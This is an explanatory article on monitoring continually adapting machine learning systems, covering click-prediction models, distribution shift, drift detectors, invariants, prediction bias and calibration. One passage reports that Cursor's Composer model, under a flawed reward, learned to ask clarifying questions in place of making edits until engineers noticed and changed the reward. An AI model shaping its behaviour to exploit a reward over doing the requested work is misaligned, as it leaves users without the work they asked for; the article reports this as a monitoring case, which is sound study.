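# Monitoring machine learning systems that keep adapting: what can be required to stay true

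## What does it mean to monitor a learning system after release?

Monitoring a machine learning system means measuring it while it serves real users and responding when the measurements reveal a problem. Such a system contains a model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers, or weights, are fitted to past examples. Many systems keep fitting their weights to new examples after release because the world they make predictions about keeps changing. Monitoring these adaptive systems requires distinguishing intended changes from signs that something has broken.

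### A model that predicts clicks

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model Google uses for advertisements on its search pages. The model takes a query, a candidate ad and details of how the page will display the ad, and estimates the probability that the user clicks. For the query "yarn for sale", the estimate might be 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, what the advertisers pay, and whether the page shows any ads at all. Whether the user then clicks is the outcome, which researchers also call the label, and it joins the log of examples the model trains on next.

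The predicted probability matters here, as well as the ranking. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual bidding rule, which multiplies the predicted probability of a click by the click's value. If a click is worth $2 and the model predicts 15.3%, the bid is 30.6 cents, but if the true probability is 10.4%, the display was worth 20.8 cents.

Google's model has billions of weights, trains on more than a hundred billion examples and answers well over 100,000 requests per second. Anil and colleagues call click data "highly non-stationary", so the 15.3% is more likely to change than the translation of a word is. The public log that Liu studied covers 40.4 million ad displays from the advertising company Avazu over ten days in October 2014. Users clicked on 18.2% of the displays on one Monday and on 15.2% the next day.

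### How such a system adapts

The oldest arrangement is retraining on a schedule. Engineers pick a recent period of data, fit a new model, check it offline and swap it in. *A Unified Batch Online Learning Framework for Click Prediction* (2018) reports a significant gain from retraining a click model after only a month, which indicates how stale the old one had become. It favors gradual, continuous updating, which it reports was more accurate and more reliable than automatic retraining.

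Google's click model learns continuously, or online. It passes through the log once, in chronological order, and continues as new examples arrive. The system records the model's prediction for each example before training on it, so every example is used for both testing and training. This procedure is called progressive validation.

Both methods need outcomes. Test-time adaptation does without them: as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes the standard form, the deployed model makes small updates from incoming inputs alone. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts the model so as to reduce the entropy of its predictions,

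H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly and zero when it puts everything on one class. The idea is that mild shifts often lower a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first, so sharpening the predictions should repair the damage. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), this assumes that confidence still goes together with correctness. Where it doesn't, the model trains on its own mistakes, and prolonged entropy minimization can reverse the early gains.

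Tent would suit a click model badly, because an estimate of 15.3% can be exactly right and sharpening would push it toward zero. Recommendation researchers have tried other label-free signals. *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) mentions TTT4Rec, which updates a recommender in real time through a self-supervised task, one whose answers come from the inputs.

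A system can also learn from how users react to it, usually through reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the system's behavior to raise a numerical reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model this way, using whether programmers accept its suggestions. It takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor releases a new version of Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, as often as every five hours, and tests each version before releasing it.

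Composer is also a small example of adaptation going wrong. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Training therefore favored asking clarifying questions over making risky edits, and nothing in the reward reversed this preference. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

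### The argument for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They object to "train-then-fix", in which developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where the environment is too complex for the system to have found the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the capacity and resources available, and a reward signal continues after release. A recommender that still sees what users click on meets both conditions. A checkers program that has provably solved the game fails the first, so it can stop learning.

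They give four reasons why the problem never settles down:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. When the ride company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, that driver is no longer available where they were.
- The surroundings change by themselves, through seasons, markets and worn hardware.
- The people in charge revise the goals.
- Situations turn up that no finite training phase contained.

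Behdin and colleagues give encouraging production evidence, but it does not quite isolate the effect of constant updating. Lyft's matching system, which began learning online in 2021, brought in over $30 million in additional annual revenue. Cursor's updated Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Both results describe the gain from a new system, and some of that gain may have come from other parts of the design. Behdin and colleagues also grant that periodic retraining is a way of learning, but they dislike that people outside the system decide when it happens.

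Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. They reply that a frozen policy in a changing world either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This shows that freezing a policy is risky, but not that a system which updates itself is safer. Fresh data can also do harm. Liu fitted a correction to several click models' probabilities using the latest six hours of data, and in about a third of cases the correction made the probabilities less accurate. Using twelve hours of data did much less harm than using six, but using 24 hours did more harm than using twelve. The case for continued updating also depends on a reward that engineers can trust, and for a while they could not trust Composer's. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise measuring performance,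 drift and safety constraints throughout operation, and keeping a fallback policy ready.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers describe the changing world as a distribution shift. Write x for the input (query, advertisement, layout) and y for the outcome (click or no click). The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which factor moves.

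In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, more people search for gifts in December, but they are as likely as before to click a given ad on a given query.

In **label shift**, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose an automated program starts loading ordinary results pages and never clicks. The number of unclicked displays grows, but the mix of queries and ads stays the same within both the clicked and unclicked groups. Under a pure label shift, the odds of a click change by the same factor for every ad. If the fall in click rate from 18.2% to 15.2% in the Avazu log had been a pure label shift, that factor would have been about 0.81, and an ad with a true click probability of 15.3% would have fallen to about 12.8%.

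In **concept drift**, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, once people hear that the yarn shop has raised its prices, the same people making the same searches click on its ad less. This is perhaps the hardest kind of drift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what the model estimates.

Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) notes that in click data, the pairs of users and items on display may change, or the propensity to click, or both. In the Avazu log, the number of displays rose from 3.2 million to 5.3 million on the day the click rate fell, so the mix of traffic may well have changed too. An engineer can't tell from the daily click rate alone which kind of shift has occurred.

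### Testing, monitoring and invariants

Testing means checking a version of the system on chosen cases before it serves real users. For a click model the cases are logged displays with known outcomes, and the choice of cases matters a good deal. Most published work on click prediction shuffles the log and holds back a random part, so the test contains displays from the same days as the training data, whereas a released model only ever faces later days. Liu compared the two methods. For logistic regression, the simplest of the three models in the study, the shuffled test put the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed click frequencies at only 55–62% of its value on the first day after training. (For the two neural networks the ratio varied too much between training runs to support a conclusion.)

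*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into live operation, needed because no test can cover every situation that arises in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a looser definition that includes any type of measurement after release. But a measurement does little for the users of a click model if nobody acts on it, so it is better to count the response as part of monitoring, such as an alert, a halted update or a return to an earlier version.

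An invariant is a property that should hold throughout a system's operation, including after every update. Conventional software has many invariants. For example, debits must equal credits in a bank's ledger, and a mismatch always means there is a fault. The obvious candidates for a click model tend to fail. Users clicked on about 17% of displays in the Avazu log as a whole, but not on either the Monday or the Tuesday. Liu regards this as ordinary day-to-day variation.

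### The question as Google's engineers put it

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google briefly described this difficulty near the end of a broader 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. "Technical debt" is a programmers' metaphor for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. They argued that machine learning systems are easy to build but hard to maintain, partly because the outside world is rarely stable. One of their examples is a threshold set by hand, such as the score above which a filter marks an email as spam. When the model updates on new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid.

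They then turn to testing. Tests of individual components and of the whole running system are valuable, they write, but in a changing world such tests can't provide sufficient evidence that the system is working as intended. It also needs live monitoring. That raises the question of what to monitor, and here they concede that "testable invariants are not always obvious", given that many of these systems are meant to adapt. They offer three starting points:

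- **Prediction bias:** the distribution of predicted outcomes should usually match the distribution of observed ones, so a click model that predicts 16% on average should see clicks on about 16% of displays.
- **Action limits:** engineers should cap what the system may do, for instance in bidding, with limits broad enough that reaching one is a reason to investigate.
- **Upstream producers:** the processes that supply the system's data should meet an agreed standard of service, and any alert about them should reach the learning system as well.

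The list comes from experience, and Sculley and colleagues report no experiment to support it. The question of what to monitor was still being raised in 2025, when one participant at workshops held by Rao and colleagues' institute said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Those workshops were mostly concerned with newer generative systems.

Sculley and colleagues are firmer about the response. Because the world changes in real time, they argue, the response must also happen in real time. They consider paging an engineer a brittle strategy when time is short, and judge that a system able to respond without direct human intervention is often well worth building. The speeds involved support their view. At 100,000 requests per second, a click model makes 60 million predictions in the ten minutes it might take someone to read the alert. In a separate discussion of obsolete code,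 they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes. They don't specify what the automatic response should be. For a click model, it could be the fallback that Behdin and colleagues recommend, such as an earlier version kept ready to serve. Automation does make a badly chosen check more harmful, since a rule that fires wrongly will take a healthy model out of service before anyone has looked at it.

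## Why is it hard to say what must stay constant?

Programmers had a precise notion of an invariant long before they deployed click models. It comes from proofs about loops, which are pieces of code that a computer repeats until some condition holds. These proofs work very well for loops, but they stop working for a system that learns.

### The invariant of a loop

Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, introduce the idea with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive whole numbers. The program subtracts the smaller number from the larger and repeats until the two are equal. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are

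(48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) → (12, 6) → (6, 6),

and the answer is 6. Both numbers change along the way, but the gcd of the pair is 6 at every step. This is the loop's invariant.

A loop invariant must hold when the loop starts (initiation), and if it holds before a pass through the loop, it must still hold after that pass (consecution). By induction, it then holds after any number of passes. For Euclid's algorithm, initiation is trivial because the loop starts with the original pair. Consecution holds because gcd(x, y) = gcd(x − y, y) whenever x > y. Once the two numbers are equal, their gcd is that number, so the program must stop on the right answer. The proof covers every pair of positive whole numbers and doesn't require running the program.

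Furia and colleagues describe an invariant as a generalized form of the program's goal. The goal here is "the result is the gcd of the original numbers", and the invariant is that every intermediate pair has the same gcd as the original numbers. So a programmer who can't state the goal has nothing to generalize. Both numbers in Euclid's loop also stay positive. The proof needs this weaker invariant too, but checking it alone would catch few errors. A faulty program that replaced both numbers with 1 would satisfy it and return the wrong answer whenever the gcd isn't 1.

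### Why the proof does not carry over

An adaptive system looks like a loop. Its state is the set of weights θ, the first training run is the start, and each update is one pass:

θ_new = θ + M(θ, D),

where D is the latest data and M is the procedure that turns the data into a change of weights. The system has no planned end, but this is not the obstacle. Programmers prove similar invariants for software objects, which may stay in use indefinitely, by showing that a property holds when the program creates the object and that every operation preserves it.

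Proving consecution means showing that an update preserves the property for every D that could arrive, which is hard for a click model because D is whatever millions of people happened to do. A bank's ledger program also has to handle any amount a customer enters, but the ledger stays balanced because the code writes a debit and a matching credit each time. That property concerns only the program's own records, whereas the properties people want from a click model, such as a low error on today's traffic, also depend on the world. They can become false without any update, as if someone changed the 48 to a 50 while Euclid's program was running.

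Engineers also lack a full specification of the goal. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning precisely when they can't effectively express the desired behavior in software logic without outside data. For example, they train a model to predict which ads each user will click because they can't write out the answers themselves. Engineers can't easily specify the system one part at a time either. Under the principle Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything," if the distribution of one input changes, retraining may alter how the model uses all the others.

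The nearest thing to a loop invariant for learning may be the method that Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) propose in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They require that, for any new dataset D whatsoever,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where φ is a score for bad behavior, such as the error rate, δ is the highest acceptable value, and E is the average over the cases (x, y) of a task the model has already learned. Both of the loop conditions reappear. D may be empty, so the starting weights must meet the requirement themselves. For the later steps, the method computes a region of weights around the starting point and certifies that every point in it meets the requirement. Any training procedure may then propose an update, and if the new weights fall outside the region, the method moves them back to a point inside it. In the simplest version each weight has a permitted range,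 and a weight that leaves its range goes back to the nearest end.

This avoids the problem of uncontrolled data, because the guarantee no longer depends on what D contains. But the method still needs the written goal, in the form of φ, δ and a sample of cases. The bound measured on the sample must be lower than the error rate being certified. With 1,000 held-out cases, it must be about 6.1% or less to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, by the standard inequality the method uses. The calculation of the region also becomes looser as networks get deeper, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can end up effectively frozen. In one of their image experiments, they trained the whole network on the first task and only its final layer on the later ones.

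### Too strict or too loose

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that an update procedure that never changes anything always satisfies their requirement if the starting weights do. To leave room for learning, they therefore look for the largest region of weights they can certify. But a larger region isn't always better for learning. In one of their runs, the regions that were best for learning the next task appeared early, and the region kept growing after that. The later regions seemed to gain their size from weights that made little difference to the output. When there are several old tasks to protect, the permitted region is the overlap of the regions for each task, so adding a requirement can only shrink it.

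The guarantee may also prevent a click model from making a correction it needs, because it requires the model to keep predicting well on cases like the old ones. That requirement is sensible for a model that should still recognize the digit 3 after learning the digit 8. But under concept drift, as when the yarn shop raises its prices, weights that fit last month's clicks are wrong for this month's.

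A looser requirement avoids this, but it lets failures through. Suppose that engineers monitor the click model's average prediction, and that it follows the click rates in the Avazu log, 18.2% on the Monday and 15.2% on the Tuesday. If they require the average to stay between 16.5% and 17.5%, they get an alarm on both days although nothing is wrong. If they widen the range to 15–19%, both days pass. Now suppose a bug doubles every prediction in a country that supplies a tenth of the traffic. On a day when the average should be 17%, it becomes

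0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 34% = 18.7%,

which also passes, while advertisers in that country bid twice what they should. No choice of range fixes this, because the ordinary movement from Monday to Tuesday is larger than the effect of the bug. The engineers would have to watch something that ordinary movement leaves alone.

### Why an alarm on any shift is the wrong test

One option is to require only that the data stay the same, instead of requiring some property of the system to stay constant. Drift detectors, which are common, check this by comparing incoming data with a reference sample, usually the training data, and raising an alarm when a statistical test finds a difference.

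Drift detectors are noisy on small samples. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that one popular measure, the population stability index, gave frequent false alarms when each batch had fewer than about 200 cases. With large samples, nearly every real difference becomes detectable, including those that require no action. The Avazu log has millions of ad displays a day. If one treats them as independent, the gap between the Monday and Tuesday click rates is more than a hundred times its standard error, so any test would correctly report a shift even though the engineers would have nothing to repair.

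Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the distinction that matters for an alarm is whether a shift harms the model. They compare the model's risk, or expected error, before and after the shift. A shift is harmful if

R_now > R_baseline + ε,

where R_baseline is the risk on the original data, R_now is the risk on current data, and ε is a tolerance that someone chooses in advance. Any other shift is benign, including one that lowers the error.

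Their examples show that the type of shift doesn't determine whether it does harm. In the first, two classes of points in the plane are each scattered around their own center with a standard deviation of 1. The centers are four units apart, and class 1 makes up 70% of the cases. The best classifier for this mix misclassifies about 2.1% of them. If class 1 falls to 30%, a large label shift, the same classifier's error rises to about 3.0%, which is harmless if an increase of up to five percentage points is tolerable. In the second example, the centers are only two units apart, so the classes overlap more, and class 1 starts at 25%. The best classifier for this mix misclassifies about 12.7% of cases. If class 1 falls to 10%, that classifier's error drops to about 8.7%, but if class 1 rises to 75%, its error roughly doubles to 26%. Of these three label shifts, only the rise from 25% to 75% exceeds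 the tolerance.

The visible size of a change is not a good guide either. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks the mildest to a human.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that a drift detector for chest X-rays detected the arrival of COVID-19, while the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones stayed relatively stable. The paper treats this as a weakness of tracking performance, which did not reveal a change that was obvious to clinicians. That is fair if the purpose is to notice changes in the patients, but if the purpose is to decide whether the model needs attention, the same result counts against the drift detector.

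Drift detectors still have an advantage over measures of risk, because they don't need outcomes. Whether a change is harmful also depends on which error one chooses to measure. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* makes this point about X-ray classifiers, whose accuracy, calibration and results for a particular group of patients can each suffer separately. In the first example above, after class 1 falls from 70% to 30%, the classifier still gets nearly all the answers right, but a case to which it gives a probability of 50% now belongs to class 1 only about 16% of the time. This would hardly affect a filter that only sorts cases into two groups, but a bidder in an auction who multiplies the probability by the value of a click would bid about three times too much on such cases.

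The definition also assumes that the model stays the same. Suppose a system has a baseline risk of 12% and a tolerance of five percentage points. If it retrains itself and the new model has a baseline risk of 15%, the alarm level rises from 17% to 20%, so the check becomes less strict because the model got worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow a fixed limit instead, such as an alarm whenever accuracy drops below 80%, but then someone has to know what limit is reasonable when outcomes may have become harder to predict.

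Even when a drift alarm is correct, an engineer can tell little from it about what caused the shift or how to respond. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website whose logs suddenly show fewer page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change of data format may have corrupted the logs, in which case retraining would fit the model to corrupted data. The statistical alert is the same in each case. Leest and colleagues add that some failures don't appear as a detectable shift.

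False alarms take up engineers' time and can also lead them to miss real drops in performance. In the interviews behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the most commonly discussed problem with alerts was that they fired while the model was performing adequately. Engineers grew tired of these alerts and silenced them. One interviewee's company had built another model to decide which alerts were worth reading. The 91 practitioners surveyed for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) still reported alert fatigue and trouble setting thresholds, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (November 2026), a literature review, lists alert quality and threshold configuration among current challenges. In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas built an alarm that ignores benign shift, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed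 Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes another.

### A fixed threshold on a changing model

Keeping the wrong thing constant can do harm even when the data have not shifted. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a threshold set by hand, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a spam filter gives every message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.8. The engineers retrain the model, and the new one ranks messages better, meaning that it more reliably scores spam above legitimate mail. They leave the threshold at 0.8 and run both models on the same messages.

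| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages blocked at 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Spam among them | 990 | 1,300 |
| Legitimate messages among them | 10 | 100 |
| Precision (share of blocked messages that are spam) | 99% | 93% |

The better model blocks ten times as many legitimate messages. It ranks messages well, but its scores run higher, so 0.8 now marks a less suspicious message than it used to. At a threshold of 0.9, the new model might block 1,150 messages, 1,140 of them spam, which would beat the old model on both counts. The engineers kept the threshold at 0.8, although they cared about something like the 99%.

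It is hard to be sure even of that, because the retrained filter also stops 310 more spam messages while blocking 90 more legitimate ones, and some users might accept the exchange. A rule that precision must be at least 99% would settle the question, but no such rule existed when somebody typed in 0.8. Nobody had written that goal down, and the old model happened to meet it. Tracking the number of blocked messages wouldn't settle the question either, because a wave of spam could raise that number by 40% with the old model still in place.

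Sculley and colleagues mention one remedy, having the system learn the threshold from held-out data. After each update, it would look for the lowest threshold that still gives 99% precision. This requires recent messages with known outcomes, and someone has to choose the 99% target.

The problem is harder when one organization sets the threshold and another updates the model. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 for categories such as violence and harassment. OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that customers' policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A customer who blocks everything above 0.8 has the same problem as the spam engineers, but OpenAI decides when to retrain the model.

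### How far practice has come

The best recent account of how monitoring is done in practice is NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues at the US standards institute. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a wider consortium. They sort monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the click model.

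| Category | Question | Example for a click model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the predicted probabilities still match the clicks? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does each answer arrive in time for the auction? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Can an advertiser see why an ad stopped appearing? |
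| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Are automated programs generating fake clicks? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Do ads for a restricted product appear where they are illegal? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Which businesses can no longer reach customers? |

Adaptation causes the least trouble for requirements in the operational row. An engineer can set a response-time limit in milliseconds once, and it applies whatever the model has learned. The goal itself is harder to state for functionality, and Rao and colleagues found that the basic parts of a check were missing there. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all. They wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning agreed distances from the baseline at which someone must review or correct the system. They also lacked good records of true outcomes,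 which often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. Practitioners were therefore often missing R_baseline, ε and the data for R_now in Podkopaev and Ramdas's inequality. One attendee asked how the monitoring of drift changes when monitoring and intervention form a tighter loop, as they do in any system that retrains itself, but the report records no answer.

This evidence is good enough to show that the gaps exist, but it is a poor guide to how common they are, because Rao and colleagues worked from notes of what people said, sorted by theme. They also mainly had generative systems in mind. The owner of a click model is better placed than most of their attendees, since clicks arrive quickly and in large numbers. But clicks don't provide a tolerance or a baseline that stays valid through updates. Rao and colleagues also found that the right measures depend heavily on the use, so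 a standards body is unlikely to be able to publish one set of thresholds for everybody.

### Five places to look for an invariant

The click rate, the weights, the distribution of the data and the score threshold are all poor candidates, because a healthy system may need to change any of them. There are at least five other places to look:

- **Inputs.** Engineers can require that data arrive complete, on time and in the agreed format, whatever the data reveal about the world. Such a rule could catch the corrupted page-visit logs and ignore the marketing campaign.
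- **Actions.** Ordinary code outside the model can cap what the system does, for instance the share of messages a filter may block in an hour. Like the rule that Euclid's numbers stay positive, a cap can hold at every step and still permit wrong answers.
- **The relation of predictions to outcomes.** The click rate may fall from 18.2% to 15.2% as long as the predictions fall with it. The spam filter's 99% precision is a requirement of a similar kind, and checking either one takes true outcomes.
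- **The step from one version to the next.** Engineers can require each new version to be no worse than an earlier one by more than a set margin. This resembles consecution, with a measurement in place of the proof.
- **Long-run error.** The system may do badly on any particular day, but its average error over a long period has to stay within a bound.

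## Should predictions match outcomes on average?

A click rate can fall overnight without anything being wrong with the model, but the model's predictions ought to fall with it. Prediction bias measures whether they do. For n displays with predicted probabilities p_1, …, p_n and outcomes y_1, …, y_n (1 for a click, 0 for none),

prediction bias = (p_1 + … + p_n)/n − (y_1 + … + y_n)/n.

Google's *Classification*, a page of its online machine learning course, presents this as a quick check that can reveal problems early. Sculley and colleagues asked for two whole distributions of labels to match. But a click has only two possible values, so its rate determines its distribution, and checking the requirement means comparing two averages.

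### Why the property can survive retraining

The formula doesn't include the weights or any particular click rate. The average prediction can therefore change from day to day, and engineers can replace the model with a completely different one, without creating bias. A model that predicted the true probability of every click would pass every day, apart from failures due to chance.

The comparison also exposes the bug from the previous section, which doubled one country's predictions and raised the average prediction from 17% to 18.7%. Users still clicked on 17% of displays, so the bias is 1.7 percentage points. That is much larger than the click rate's sampling error, which is about 0.12 points on 100,000 displays.

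Training itself also pushes the bias toward zero. The simplest case is logistic regression, which Google used for click prediction when McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described its system. Training minimizes the log loss,

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

and the slope of this loss with respect to the weight on an input x_j is (p − y)x_j. Such models normally include a constant input equal to 1, whose weight sets the general level of the predictions. At the minimum, the slopes for each weight add up to zero over the training data. For the constant input this means

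Σ(p_i − y_i) = 0,

so the predicted clicks add up to exactly the observed ones. The same holds for any input that is 1 on some displays and 0 on the rest, such as "the user is on a phone", and there the sum covers the phone displays alone. A retrained model has this property whatever data it was fitted to. Anil and colleagues report that Google's typical training objective gives zero bias in aggregate on a validation set, though the error on individual examples often isn't zero.

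The equality is exact only on the training data, and only if training reaches the minimum without regularization, a penalty on large weights that helps keep the model from memorizing its examples. An older version of Google's course lists overly strong regularization as a cause of prediction bias, along with missing inputs, noisy data, bugs and unrepresentative training samples.

A sampling bug could do this in McMahan and colleagues' system. To save computation, they trained on every query that led to a click but only a fraction r of the others, and gave each of those a weight of 1/r to compensate. Suppose r is 10%, each query shows one ad, and the true click rate is 3%. If a bug dropped the weights, the model would learn a click rate of 3/(3 + 9.7), or about 24%. Its ranking of the ads might hardly change, so a test of ranking could miss the bug, but the prediction bias would be about 21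 percentage points.

Zero bias on live traffic also depends on that traffic resembling the training data. A model still predicting Monday's 18.2% on Tuesday would have a bias of three points, and advertisers bidding by its predictions would bid about 20% too much. The cause would be ordinary daily variation, which often triggers drift alarms too, but a bias alarm here would point to an error that costs money.

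### Sixty missing clicks

Suppose the model serves 10,000 displays (called impressions in advertising) with an average predicted click rate of 3%. That implies 300 clicks, but users click 240 times, a rate of 2.4%. The bias is 0.6 percentage points, and the average prediction is 25% higher than the actual rate.

Some of the gap could be chance. If the predictions are right and the clicks are independent, the standard deviation of the number of clicks is about

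√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17.

This is exact if every prediction is 3%, and slightly too large if the predictions vary around that average. The shortfall of 60 is 3.5 times the sampling error, and chance would produce a gap of that size in either direction only about once in 2,000 samples. Real clicks are not quite independent, since one person may make several, so the true sampling error is probably somewhat more than 17, but it would have to be nearly twice that to make the gap unremarkable. With 1,000 displays, the same proportions would give 24 clicks where the model predicted 30, with a sampling error of more than five, so an engineer could conclude very little from the gap.

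The engineers split the data by device to locate the fault. The table gives invented results for two days. The model predicts 3% on average for every device on both days.

| Device | Displays | Predicted clicks | Sampling error | Observed, day A | Observed, day B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 5,000 | 150 | 12 | 153 | 195 |
| Phone | 4,000 | 120 | 11 | 60 | 75 |
| Tablet | 1,000 | 30 | 5 | 27 | 30 |
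| All | 10,000 | 300 | 17 | 240 | 300 |

On day A the whole shortfall comes from phones, where users clicked half as often as predicted. Perhaps a new page layout hides the ads on small screens. On day B the total is exactly right, but desktop and phone are both wrong by about four times their sampling error, in opposite directions.

McMahan and colleagues ran into this problem at Google, where a small overall gain could hide a mixture of gains and losses in different countries or on different query topics. They computed their measures hourly, broke them down by country, topic and page layout, and built a visual display because there were hundreds of useful ways to slice the data. In *The ML Test Score*, a list of 28 checks for machine learning systems, Breck, Cai and colleagues ask for zero bias on slices as well as overall. They interviewed 36 teams at Google, and one team with a global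 service realized during the interview that it had no way to detect poor predictions confined to a single country. But an engineer who checks 300 slices and investigates every gap above two standard errors will find about 14 such gaps by chance alone.

Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 would correct day A's total, with 240 clicks predicted and 240 observed, but it would spoil the desktop predictions, which had been accurate. The model would now predict 120 clicks on desktop, where users made 153, and 96 on phones, where they made 60. The older course from Google advises against such a "calibration layer" where possible, because it treats the symptom and becomes one more thing to maintain.

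McMahan and colleagues did use a correction, because the auction needed accurate probabilities even when nobody had found the cause of an error. Their simplest version replaced each prediction p with γp^κ, with γ and κ chosen to fit recent data. A more flexible curve significantly reduced the bias at both the high and low ends of the range. Both positions are reasonable if engineers measure the bias before and after the correction. Otherwise, an automatic correction that forces predictions to match outcomes on average also removes the evidence of a fault.

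### Unbiased and useless

A model that predicts 3% for every ad on every query passes the overall check whenever the click rate is 3%. Sculley and colleagues, who call this a null model, raise the objection themselves. The model would be nearly useless in an auction, because it would treat an ad for yarn and an ad for car insurance as equally likely to attract a click from someone searching for yarn. Checking each device separately would expose it if people on phones click less than people on desktops, but a null model that predicted the average for each device would pass that check too. Breck and colleagues conclude that bias can reveal a problem but that its absence doesn't make a model good.

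Calibration is a stronger requirement. It demands that among all the cases in which the model predicts v, the outcome should occur with frequency v:

E[Y | prediction = v] = v for every v.

A calibrated model has no prediction bias, because its errors average to zero at each prediction level and so also overall. But a model with no prediction bias can still be uncalibrated. Suppose every display has a true click probability of 3%, and the model predicts 1% for half of them and 5% for the other half. The average prediction is right, but the predictions are a third of what they should be for one half and two-thirds too high for the other. Writers often confuse the two properties. Breck and colleagues, for example, explain zero bias by saying that 90% of predictions of 0.9 should come true, which is calibration.

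Checking calibration takes more data because the engineer has to compare averages within buckets of similar predictions. Measuring each of ten buckets as precisely as the total in the example above takes about 100,000 displays altogether, if every bucket has a click rate near 3%. The result also depends on where the engineer draws the boundaries between buckets. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids drawing boundaries by sorting the cases by prediction and finding the interval with the largest accumulated gap between predictions and outcomes. It reports the gap both in absolute terms and as a multiple of the sampling error, because a gap of five percentage points may be 20 times the sampling error in one dataset and only twice in another. A perfectly calibrated model scores about 1.6 on the second scale, not zero, because the method always picks the worst interval.

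Even so, the null model passes. It always predicts 3%, and 3% of those displays get a click, so it is perfectly calibrated.

### Calibration on many overlapping groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) raises a concern about calibration in lending. Suppose the members of some community repay loans less often on average. A lender could give every member that average probability and be perfectly calibrated on the community, while turning away all the members who would have repaid. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration on every group in a large family at the same time. The groups may overlap, and an engineer can define them by any simple rule on the inputs, such as a combination of four attributes.

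The overlaps matter in advertising too. Suppose ads are shown 2,500 times on each combination of device (phone or desktop) and country (Canada or the United States), and the model predicts 75 clicks for each combination. Canadian phones and American desktops get 105 clicks each, while American phones and Canadian desktops get 45 each. Phones then have 150 clicks in total, as predicted, and so do desktops, Canada and the United States. Checking by device or by country alone shows no error, but the predictions for all four combinations are wrong by 3.5 times their sampling error.

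The null model fails this stricter test if the family contains a large enough group whose click rate differs from the average. How strict the test is therefore depends on which groups the family contains. If it contained every possible group, the model would have to predict the true probability for each individual, which cannot be learned from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the family to groups that can be identified with limited computation.

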